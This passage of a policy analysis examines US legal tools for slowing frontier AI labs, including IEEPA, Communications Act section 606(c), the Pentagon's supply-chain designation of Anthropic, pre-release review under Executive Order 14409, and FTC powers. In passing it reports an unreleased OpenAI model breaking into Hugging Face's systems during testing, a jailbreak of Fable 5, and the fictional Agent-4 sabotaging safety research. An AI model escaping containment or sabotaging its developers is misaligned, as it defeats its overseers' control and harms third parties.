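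Roberts, writing for the majority, accepted that "regulate" is a broad word, meaning to control something or direct it by rule, but said it doesn't usually mean to tax. The government couldn't name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates the trading of securities but can't tax it. IEEPA uses "regulate" for both imports and exports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

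The government argued that if the president can ban imports, he can also take the milder step of taxing them. Roberts answered that a tax is a different kind of power because it raises revenue. None of the other verbs in IEEPA authorizes the president to raise revenue.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied it and refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough, so no majority applied the doctrine to IEEPA. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented, and Kavanaugh argued for an exception to the doctrine in foreign affairs.

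A training ban would avoid the problem that led the Court to strike down the tariffs. IEEPA doesn't mention taxes, but it includes the word "prohibit", so the government wouldn't have to stretch the meaning of "regulate". The majority also wrote that the president can use IEEPA for "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which confirms that he can give orders to American companies. But a lab isn't engaging in foreign commerce when it trains a model in Ohio, even if it hopes to sell the model abroad.

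The decision gives more support to limits on imported chips. Kagan wrote that import quotas fit comfortably within the power to regulate importation, though the Court did not decide how far that power extends. A quota would affect American labs because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips they use. It would still need a foreign threat to justify it, and it would only slow the building of future clusters.

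An order against domestic training would have trouble getting five votes at the Supreme Court. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would probably demand clear authorization from Congress. Roberts considered it significant that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century, and a lab could similarly argue that no president has used it to halt an American company's work at home.

As Gorsuch pointed out, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson have read other broad statutes generously in past cases, including one on cancelling student debt during the COVID-19 emergency. That might make them seem more promising for the government, but Kagan starts from the words of a statute, and IEEPA's require a foreign interest. The three dissenters in the tariff case, including Kavanaugh, were the most receptive to the president's claims, though Kavanaugh's argument about foreign affairs would carry less weight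 in a dispute over a domestic training run.

Roberts objected that the president was claiming a power to set tariffs of unlimited amount, duration and scope, so an order that named one model, limited the size of further training and expired after 90 days would be a little easier to defend. It would still have to involve a foreign interest.

### Closing data centres under the Communications Act

Under Section 606(c), the president must proclaim a war or national emergency and consider it necessary to act "in the interest of national security or defense". Neither the Communications Act nor the National Emergencies Act defines "national emergency", so a purely domestic danger from AI could qualify.

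After declaring a national emergency, the president could close radio stations and certain electronic devices, or let the government use or control them. The statute covers any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

Bullock and colleagues think this definition technically covers many modern computers. Processors commonly run at a few gigahertz, and computers emit radio waves in that range. On the broadest reading, a server might also count as a navigational aid if it runs an AI system that can help someone plot a course.

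That reading fits poorly with the rest of the definition. Congress seems to have had in mind radio signals that a ship or aircraft could use to navigate, and chips inside a building would be of little use for that. Bullock and colleagues add that some data centres may fall outside the statute because they send data through optical fibre. The light in those cables has a frequency of roughly 200,000 gigahertz, about 2,000 times the statute's upper limit. The president might be able to shut down a data centre's radio equipment, but the chips could keep training models without it.

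If a court accepted the broad reading, section 606(c) would be unusually powerful. The government could close a lab's servers, which would stop training, internal use and customer service at the same time. The power to "use or control" a device might also let officials block only new training, by taking control of the servers and continuing to run the lab's existing models for hospitals and other customers.

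Bullock and colleagues thought in 2024 that officials were unlikely to use section 606(c) on AI systems, because doing so would be unprecedented and courts might not apply the statute to them. The tariff decision has made it riskier. All six justices in the majority counted it against the president that no earlier president had found a tariff power in IEEPA, and a lab could make the same point about section 606(c) and AI. A lab could also easily argue that Congress didn't give the president control of the AI industry in a law about radio.

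### How far each power could reach

The two statutes look much more useful on their broadest readings than on the readings a court would probably adopt.

| What officials want to stop | IEEPA: strongest reading | IEEPA: most probable reading | Section 606(c): strongest reading | Section 606(c): most probable reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a lab's own chips | Yes, if a foreign shareholder's stake is enough | No | Yes | No |
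| Training on chips that a foreigner owns or has a direct claim on | Yes | Possibly, until the lab moves or refinances | Yes | No |
| Internal use of a finished model | Yes, if a foreign shareholder's stake is enough | No | Yes | No |
| Foreign customers' use of a model | Yes | Probably not, because of the exception for information | Yes, by closing the servers | No |
| Sending model weights abroad | Yes | Unclear | Partly, by closing the servers that hold them | No |
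| Imports of new AI chips | Yes | Yes, with a foreign threat to justify it | No | No |

A legally weak order could still have some effect, because a lab has to decide whether to obey before a court rules. Since violating an order under IEEPA can carry a 20-year prison sentence, executives might well pause a training run while their lawyers asked for an injunction, even if they expected to win. The slowdown would last only until a judge suspended the order.

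## Withholding federal contracts and blacklisting a company

As a customer, the government can pressure a lab without declaring an emergency or finding that a foreign interest is involved. It can write conditions into its contracts, stop buying from a lab that rejects them, or designate the lab a supply chain risk. The designation bars the lab from specified government contracts on security grounds and stops other contractors from using its products in their work on those contracts.

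The Pentagon used all of these measures against Anthropic in 2026. The dispute shows how much pressure the government can apply as a buyer and how a lab responds, although the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift restrictions on its models rather than slow down.

### Conditions, cancellations and designations

An agency needs little legal authority to put a condition in a contract, because the company agrees to it by signing. Presidents usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 to impose the same condition on contracts across the whole government. The Act lets them set policies for economical and efficient purchasing.

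A lab that breaks a condition of its federal contract can lose the contract. If it knowingly lies about its compliance to get paid, it can also owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties, under the False Claims Act. *Contractor FCA Risk After DEI Order Survives Court Challenge* (Fritzinger, Leonard and Prosen, 2026) discusses this risk for companies covered by President Trump's order on contractors' diversity programmes.

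The federal government can easily stop buying from a company. Most federal contracts let the agency cancel "for convenience", which means that it pays for the work already done but doesn't have to show that the company did anything wrong. Barring a company from contracts across the executive branch, known as debarment, is harder. Officials must give reasons and let the company respond. They also normally need a cause such as fraud or serious failure to perform, and training a large model is neither of these.

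Two statutes allow supply chain risk designations. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and section 4713 of Title 41 lets the head of any executive agency protect that agency's information technology. Both require a written finding that excluding the company is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They differ in how they define the risk and in the procedural rights they give the company.

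| Power | What officials must find | Notice to the company | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract condition | Nothing about the company | The proposed terms | Whatever the lab agrees to give up |
| Cancellation for convenience | That cancelling is in the government's interest | Written notice | Work under that contract |
| Section 3252 | A significant risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system | None required beforehand, though officials must notify Congress | Use in the Pentagon's national security systems, including by contractors |
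| Section 4713 | A significant risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product | Notice and 30 days to respond, which officials can postpone if the need is urgent | Use in an agency's covered purchases, including by contractors |

### The Pentagon's demand

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24, he gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept that language. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

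Anthropic refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks and that it wanted to keep working with the military.

On the day of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI the same day.

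Anthropic refused again within hours. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* argued that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans violates their rights. It said "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change the company's position and promised to sue over any designation.

Hegseth signed the formal section 4713 finding on March 3, and Anthropic received notices under both statutes the next day. He invoked the exception for urgent cases, so the company had no chance to respond beforehand. On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by September 2.

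The notices were much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei read the section 3252 notice as covering Claude only when a customer used it directly in a Pentagon contract. He also offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the changeover. The Pentagon still needed Anthropic's models. It used them to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

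### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other measures, including the president's instruction, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. In the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March 26, Lin suspended those measures while the case continued.

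On April 8, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit left the section 4713 designation in force until it could hear the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A lab could expect similar reasoning if officials presented a slowdown order as a wartime security measure, although an order to halt all its training would cause far more financial harm.

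Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the government's evidence for its actions as "slim". Lin held that section 3252 applies only if there is an adversary who engages in sabotage or subversion, and that a company openly enforcing its contract in good faith is not one. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by trying to make a public example of Anthropic.

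On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, did not dispute Lin's conclusion that Anthropic lacked a bad motive. But he read "otherwise manipulate" as covering any supplier that controls how its product works, whatever its reasons. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which he considered manipulation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports his concern that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military expected it to.

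Anthropic had argued that the Pentagon could have cancelled its contract, which would have been less intrusive than labelling the company a security threat. Katsas replied that cancelling the contract for the same stated reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much. He also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

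The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the government could notify Anthropic promptly after the decision and let it contest the decision then, because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. On the free speech claim, the majority found that the Pentagon had dropped Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and noted that it had kept pursuing the relationship through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety.

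Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" appears in a list with sabotage and malicious tampering and should mean something similarly hostile or deceptive. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

Her warning matters for a slowdown because every lab shapes its models through training and most can change or withdraw them at any time. The National Law Review points out that even a software company's ability to cut off nonpaying customers might now count as a risk. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could probably designate any frontier lab that sells to it. But officials would still have to connect the finding to the security of government systems, and they would have difficulty explaining how a lab's next training run threatens a system that doesn't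 use the resulting model.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. Anthropic also objects that the judges excused Hegseth's failure to give it notice because they reasoned that hearing from the company first wouldn't have changed his mind.

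On November 18, the government opposed the request to rehear the case (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

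### What the lost contract was worth

Anthropic's known contract with the Pentagon, awarded in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million. The table compares that full amount, as if the Pentagon would have paid it all in a single year, with Anthropic's annualized revenue. Each revenue figure is an unaudited quarterly figure from the company's stock market filings, multiplied by four.

| Quarter | Revenue (unaudited) | Annual rate | Contract as a share of annual rate |
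|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $787 million | $3.1 billion | 6.4% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | 0.4% |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | 0.3% |

The 2025 figure comes from The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Losing the contract would have hurt Anthropic when the Pentagon awarded it. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in about $184 million a day, so the contract equaled about 26 hours of revenue.

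This estimate leaves out Anthropic's sales to other agencies, which Trump's instruction also targeted. But federal agencies would have to spend about $3.4 billion a year on Claude, or 17 times the whole Pentagon contract, to account for even 5% of the company's revenue at the latest rate. Few companies would give up a training run to protect such a small share of their sales, especially if they thought the next model would bring in more customers.

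This pressure also weakens as the labs grow. An official who planned in 2025 to use contracts to slow a lab in 2027 could find that the lab had grown many times larger while the government's spending had barely changed.

### Losing contractors and cloud companies

A designation can cost a lab much more than its own contract, because many of its private customers also work for the Pentagon. Under a standard clause in federal contracts, a contractor can't provide or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review says it is unclear whether this covers, for example, a personnel system that runs on Claude and handles staff who work on both military and civilian projects. The Pentagon has also been asking contractors to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. Some contractors may drop Claude entirely because that is easier than proving where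 they use it.

Around 250 of Anthropic's customers each spent at least $10 million with it in the year to September 2026. If 20 of them left because of the designation, the company would lose at least $200 million a year in revenue, as much as the entire Pentagon contract.

Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in missed business, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but the company had a reason to stress the harm in court. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes a similar warning in Anthropic's prospectus, where companies tend to list every risk they can think of.

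The section 4713 designation didn't stop Anthropic from growing, whatever its true cost. The company's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the designation was in force. On November 19, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The price closed at $97.17 that day and had fallen to about $88 before trading opened the next morning. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, but the shares were already falling, so his remarks may have had little to do with the decline.

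Hegseth's February ban on all business between defense contractors and Anthropic was the measure that might have slowed the company. Anthropic rents most of its computing power. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, the company's filing lists computing contracts worth about $637 billion with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and three smaller suppliers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If Hegseth had enforced the ban literally, each would have had to choose between the military and Anthropic. A lab that lost its cloud suppliers would have to stop training models, using them internally and serving customers.

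Not all of these companies would have chosen the military over Anthropic. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which Google, Amazon and Microsoft share with Oracle, has a ceiling of $9 billion, far less than Anthropic plans to spend with those three. They have other federal business to protect, but Anthropic is now one of their biggest customers. The threat would probably work better on SpaceX, which depends heavily on military launches.

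Anthropic argued from the start that Hegseth had no statutory power to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company, and Judge Lin ruled against the ban in August. The designation that survived in the D.C. Circuit applies only to government work, so it does not restrict Anthropic's access to chips. To cut a lab off from its cloud suppliers by barring contractors from doing business with it, officials would need a statute that lets them regulate contractors' private business, and neither section 3252 nor section 4713 does.

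### Could a contract cap all of a lab's training?

Suppose the Pentagon agrees to buy a lab's model only if the lab promises that for a year it won't start any training run above a certain size, for any customer. The condition would apply to the lab's whole business, even though the government is buying only one product.

The best precedent for the government is probably *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, a D.C. Circuit case from 1979. President Carter had required large contractors to follow his guidelines on wages and prices throughout their businesses, not just in their government work. The court upheld the order because lower wages and prices would probably make federal purchases cheaper. A president can therefore impose conditions that reach beyond the contract if they are connected closely enough to economical and efficient purchasing.

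The government would struggle to show that connection for a cap on all training. The model the Pentagon is buying already exists, and stopping work on its successor wouldn't make it cheaper or more reliable. Officials could argue that a lab racing to build its next model neglects the security of its current one, but a judge might ask why they hadn't just required better security. The appeals courts that blocked President Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors' staff thought he had exceeded his authority under the same 1949 Act, and a training cap has less to do with the work the government is paying for.

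Narrower terms would be much safer in court. The Pentagon could require a lab to test every model it supplies, to report signs that a model is sabotaging its own developers, or to let the military check each update before changing an approved version. These terms all concern the product. They might delay the Pentagon's version, but the lab could keep training newer models and selling them to everyone else.

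A lab could also object on free speech grounds. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal AIDS money to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the government can't use funding to control speech outside the programme it is paying for. The lab would have to persuade a court that training a model is speech to benefit from that decision, and whether it is speech is an open question.

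Courts sometimes limit contracting rules that interfere with a company's other relationships. In October 2026, a federal judge in California partly suspended a law that stops the Pentagon from hiring companies whose lobbyists also represent certain Chinese firms, as Legal 500's *Alibaba Wins Injunction Against DOW’s CMC Lobbying Ban* (2026) explains. The ruling protects companies that share a lobbyist with Alibaba and rests on First Amendment concerns. Lobbying is much more clearly speech than training an AI model is. By contrast, Trump's order on contractors' diversity programmes has survived a challenge for now, so a disputed condition can stay in force for some time before a court decides whether it is legal.

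The D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling would help the government if a lab refused a training cap and lost its contract. Officials could say that they dropped the lab over a contract term and not for its views, as the majority found in Anthropic's case. That argument would protect the decision to stop buying but wouldn't give officials any power over what the lab did next.

A lab can avoid even a lawful cap by turning down the contract. Anthropic did so over two restrictions that it says had never affected a government mission, and a cap on training would harm it far more. Competitors would also gain from a lab's refusal, as OpenAI did in February, unless the government set the same condition for every lab. If every lab refused, officials would have to give in or do without the most capable models.

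A training cap would work better with a lab that wanted to slow down anyway, like OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, which accepts government oversight through its defense contract. The lab could show investors and rivals a legal obligation backed by triple damages instead of a voluntary promise. But the obligation would end with the contract, which a new administration could cancel for convenience.

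## Reviewing models before release by agreement or request

Officials can also ask a lab to hold back a model. A request needs no statute, contract or finding about the company, and if the lab agrees, there is no order for a judge to suspend. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models, and the public got them 13 days later than the company had planned.

The request built on existing voluntary testing. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, evaluate their models before release, and other leading labs joined them in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. The agreements also let the government examine new models after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements didn't cover every frontier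 lab.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had pulled an earlier draft hours before its signing ceremony in May, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. Just Security reports that the draft would have given officials 90 days with a new model, while the signed order gives them 30. Neither version made the review mandatory.

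The order's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up, among other things, a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and defending computers. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic spying agency, decides whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The order names the Commerce Department only as an adviser on the design, and Gizmodo reported in June that the White House had weakened the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

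The other was a voluntary framework for working with developers. A lab can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the lab and the government choose together. The public usually has to wait longer than the partners, so the total delay can exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick notes. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

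The threshold measures only cyber capabilities. A model like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which is dangerous because it sabotages safety research, would be covered only if it were also good enough at hacking to meet it.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This only stops officials from using section 3 as their authority for a licensing system. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could use export-control law against Anthropic ten days later without violating the order. Section 5 also gives no one the right to enforce the order in court, so Anthropic couldn't have sued if the government had violated it.

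### How a request delayed GPT-5.6

Officials acted before the framework was in place. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release.

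OpenAI started a limited preview the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post and said the company had been planning an open launch that day.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the preview. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. TechSpot, relaying a report by The Information, said the administration would approve customers case by case. It added that officials wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hackers and hostile governments could get the models.

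Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Fortune, 2026). Lutnick had signed the letter that took Anthropic's models offline two weeks before the preview, so OpenAI was negotiating with an official who had just shown he could act against a lab.

The approval came on July 7, when a source confirmed it to Axios and OpenAI announced a launch date. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported the news on July 8, and OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9. The 13-day delay consisted of 11 days waiting for approval and two days between approval and launch.

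Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 19 days under a binding order, and a request with no legal force delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for about two-thirds as long. But OpenAI probably lost much less than Anthropic, because it didn't have to withdraw a product that customers were already using and its partners could use GPT-5.6 throughout. Fable 5 was also offline for the first five days of the preview, so OpenAI waited only eight days while Anthropic was selling its best public model. A lab might be less willing to wait if its rivals kept selling their best models for months.

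### What is known about the framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was complete by its August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so many observers had expected the White House to publish it. The official replied that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

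Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on the White House's August 4 meetings with industry, who described it to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Attendees at an early-August meeting couldn't scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so these sources may be working from memory.

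| Question | What the order or a White House official confirms | What unnamed sources told Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Who reviews them? | The NSA director decides whether a model is covered | Officials from across the administration, with no single office in charge |
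| How long can the review last? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days |
| What happens to a model during the review? | Confidentiality, security and insider-risk rules apply to the government's access | Secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Does it cover open models? | The order makes no exception for them | No |
| Must labs report incidents publicly? | The order doesn't require it | No, there is no process for reporting incidents caused by unreleased models |

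The NSA may have a precise threshold that it shares with only a few labs, which could make the vague definition less of a problem. But in September, a source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean." Companies still had questions about whom to contact and who would see their models.

Leaving out open models is a more serious gap. A lab can't take back weights it has published, so a review before release matters most for these models. The White House may have left them out because it wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones, or because companies such as Nvidia support them. Nvidia staff attended the August briefings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

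Semafor reported that some people in the industry worry secrecy will also limit how many companies opt in, because those the White House didn't brief don't know enough about what they would be agreeing to. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unanswered questions which models the framework covers and who can see it.

### The argument that this is licensing

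Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now licenses frontier models in practice, though not formally. He points out that officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one does. The June order against Anthropic serves as the threat behind the system because it showed other labs what could happen if they refused.

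On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly called the arrangement "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows how to qualify for approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, usually a critic of regulation, told Semafor that the result looked more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

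The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary, and the text of the order supports this, since it does not require labs to submit models and sets no penalty for refusing. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss important models if major developers decline to take part, which implies that they are free to decline. OpenAI also described its own preview as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), though a company negotiating with the government over its main product has good reason to avoid contradicting officials.

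OpenAI's actions are better evidence of how the review worked than either side's description of it. The company wanted to launch GPT-5.6 on June 26 but waited until two days after it received what it described as a green light from government leaders. It wouldn't have needed a green light if it had regarded the government's request as mere advice. GPT-5.6 is therefore a clear case of de facto licensing, in which a company waits for government approval although no law requires it.

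It is harder to show that this has become a permanent system. Conner's argument rests mainly on two cases from the same month, before the framework was complete. The framework might make approval more routine, or officials might keep deciding case by case. Since the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a later model came out on time because the lab passed a review, because the NSA decided the model wasn't covered, or because the lab never asked.

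Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But he worries that a president could secretly delay one company's model while letting a rival release its own. Such favouritism would also make a slowdown less effective, because the favoured lab could take the lead.

### Why informal pressure is hard to challenge

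Legal scholar J. Benton Heath explained the advantages of this approach for officials in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, published in Just Security six days after Trump signed the order. He argues that the administration prefers to govern through broad discretion, which avoids ordinary rulemaking and, as far as possible, the courts.

A binding rule would need a statute, and a lab could challenge it in court. Executive Order 14409 cites no statute as authority for the review framework, and Heath thinks courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without a plausible statutory basis. A voluntary framework avoids this problem because a lab that agrees to wait hasn't been forced to do anything. The lab could claim that officials coerced it with threats, but it would have to prove them, and the public evidence about GPT-5.6 shows only a request and some friendly meetings.

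Heath and Conner disagree about why labs would agree to government review. Conner emphasizes fear of punishment, while Heath expects the leading labs to cooperate because they help write the rules, become "trusted partners" and are harder for smaller competitors to catch up with. Heath notes that OpenAI planned to ask policymakers for mandatory evaluations, which suggests it didn't see government review only as a burden.

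Heath wrote before the Fable 5 order and the GPT-5.6 request, which both fit Conner's explanation better. Altman didn't sound as if he had gained an advantage. Still, a lab can have both motives, and officials need at least one of them, because a lab that saw nothing to gain from cooperating and nothing to fear from refusing could release its model on schedule.

Informal promises also have a drawback for officials, who can't take a lab to court for breaking one. A lab that changed its mind could therefore release the model at once. To stop it, officials would have to use a legal power, such as an export-control letter, and defend that in court.

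### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves. The accord covers more than the three labs that commented on the draft framework.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories agreed on some deadlines when they met administration officials on December 3. By December 31, each company would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce how it planned to introduce internal controls. By January 31, 2027, minimum standards for those controls would be in place, and each company would "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

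The accord at least covers something the framework seems to neglect. Its controls are supposed to monitor whether models are aligned and keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An unreleased OpenAI model did this during internal testing when it caused the Hugging Face breach. A review that starts shortly before release would have come too late to prevent it.

But the companies hire their own auditors and write their own controls, and none of the December milestones requires them to stop training or delay a model if an auditor finds a problem. The deadline for minimum standards is four months after the signing, about as long as the whole delay in *AI 2027*.

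### What a review can delay

A review before release mostly delays the release of models rather than slowing their development. If a lab finishes a new model every 120 days and the government examines each one for 30 days, the lab's partners still get a new model every 120 days, but each arrives 30 days later. During the review, the lab's researchers can start training the next model and use the finished one to help.

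The delay could be even shorter in practice, because a lab could let officials examine a model while it tests its own safeguards. OpenAI spent several weeks testing GPT-5.6's safeguards before the preview. At the August briefings, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That makes the tests more realistic, but it also means most of the training is over before the review begins.

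The framework might restrict labs' internal use of models, depending on how one detail in the press accounts is read. Axios' sources said that "employees" would have limited access to models during the review, without making clear whose employees. If they meant the lab's staff, the framework would limit internal use for up to 30 days, which a ban on release would not do. They more likely meant government staff, because the order's rules on insider risk apply to the government's own access.

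A short safety review can miss a lot. The government had reportedly tested and approved Fable 5 before Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak. Early access would still help an official who was considering a binding order. Commerce sent its letter about Fable 5 three days after the release. An official who already had the model could send one before release and avoid shutting off a service that customers had started to rely on.

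Officials could try to stretch a review well beyond 30 days, since the order sets no limit on the partner phase. A year-long delay would require a lab to give up most of its sales of a finished model while paying for the next one, and each extra month would give it more reason to refuse. Its willingness to wait would also depend on whether it still believed in the threat of export controls. If a court rules that using a model remotely isn't an export, labs will have much less reason to wait.

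## Consumer protection, secrecy law and control of electricity

If a lab stops waiting for the government's approval, officials could still slow it down through laws that have little to do with AI. Some of these laws punish companies that mislead their customers, some require researchers to keep technical information secret, and others let state officials decide whether a data centre can connect to the power grid. None of them clearly lets an official order a lab to stop training, so any slowdown would mostly be a side effect.

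### What the FTC can punish

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

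In either case the FTC has to show an effect on consumers, which is difficult if a lab is training a model in private and hasn't sold it to anyone. The agency might have a case if the lab broke its own promises. For example, if a lab advertised that it stops training when a model becomes dangerous but secretly carried on, the FTC could argue that it deceived customers who chose it for its caution. It might make the same argument about a company that broke its public commitments under the September accord. But the FTC would only be enforcing limits that the lab had set for itself, and other labs could avoid such a case by promising less.

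The FTC could bring an unfairness case even if a company had broken no promise. It could argue that AI agents that break into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, harm people who never agreed to the risk. That might justify making a lab contain its agents better, or even stop certain tests until it did. A ban on training would be much harder to justify, because the FTC would have to show that an unfinished model was likely to hurt consumers.

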